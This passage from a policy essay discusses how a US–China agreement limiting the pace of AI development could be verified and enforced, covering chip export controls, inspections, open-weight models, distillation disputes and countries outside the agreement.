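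Those restrictions are meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a license, with an exemption for US-based companies. China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The talks still went ahead, which suggests that the restrictions don't prevent all cooperation. But they would matter far more in talks about limiting how fast either country develops AI, which these were not.

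The controls both help and hinder verification. Licenses create records of where chips go, which inspectors could use to account for them. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which those records don't cover. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy under license, while it builds up domestic production. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls still give the United States considerable room to slow down, but that advantage will shrink as Chinese production improves.

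The United States could offer China access to chips in return for inspections of how Chinese companies use them. A partial offer would be safer than lifting all export controls at once, because delivered chips are hard to take back. Stanciuc reports that the United States has so far kept export controls out of its talks on the alert system. That made sense for an alert system, but an agreement on pace would be hard to reach without discussing export controls, since counting chips would be one of the main ways to verify compliance.

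### Open weights and countries outside an agreement

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Once people have copied the weights, no government can recall them. A waiting period could stop the developer from using such a model in its own research, but it could not stop a laboratory in another country from doing so. An agreement would therefore have to apply before publication, for example by requiring developers to keep the weights private until the waiting period ended.

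China has good reasons to resist a ban on publishing model weights. Its companies publish the weights of some of their best models, and Xi presents the country as a pioneer of open-source AI, according to The Korea Times. A ban would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones that already keep their best models closed. Open weights also help with verification, because foreign evaluators can test a published model without asking its developer for access. However, those tests don't show how capable the developer's unpublished models are.

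Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, creates disputes about who caused a model's progress. American officials accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of distilling leading American models to train its Kimi K3 model. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Under a limit on pace, a developer could exceed the limit just by distilling the model of a rival that had complied. The parties would have to decide whether such gains count. A limit on each developer's total pace would at least spare them from proving where the gains came from.

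Countries outside an agreement matter most if they have many advanced chips or let foreign companies rent them. A company could keep its work at home within the limit while running research agents in a data center abroad. Members would therefore have to count the computing power their companies use anywhere in the world. Suppliers could also refuse to sell chips to data centers that reject inspections. Such refusals would cover most advanced chips as long as only a few suppliers make them, but not chips that a country outside the agreement already has.

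Other countries may also object to a limit that two governments negotiate without them. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning saying AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries. Even if the limit applied only near the frontier, countries that host large data centers would have to accept inspections long before it restricted their own developers. They could reasonably ask for a say in the rules in return.
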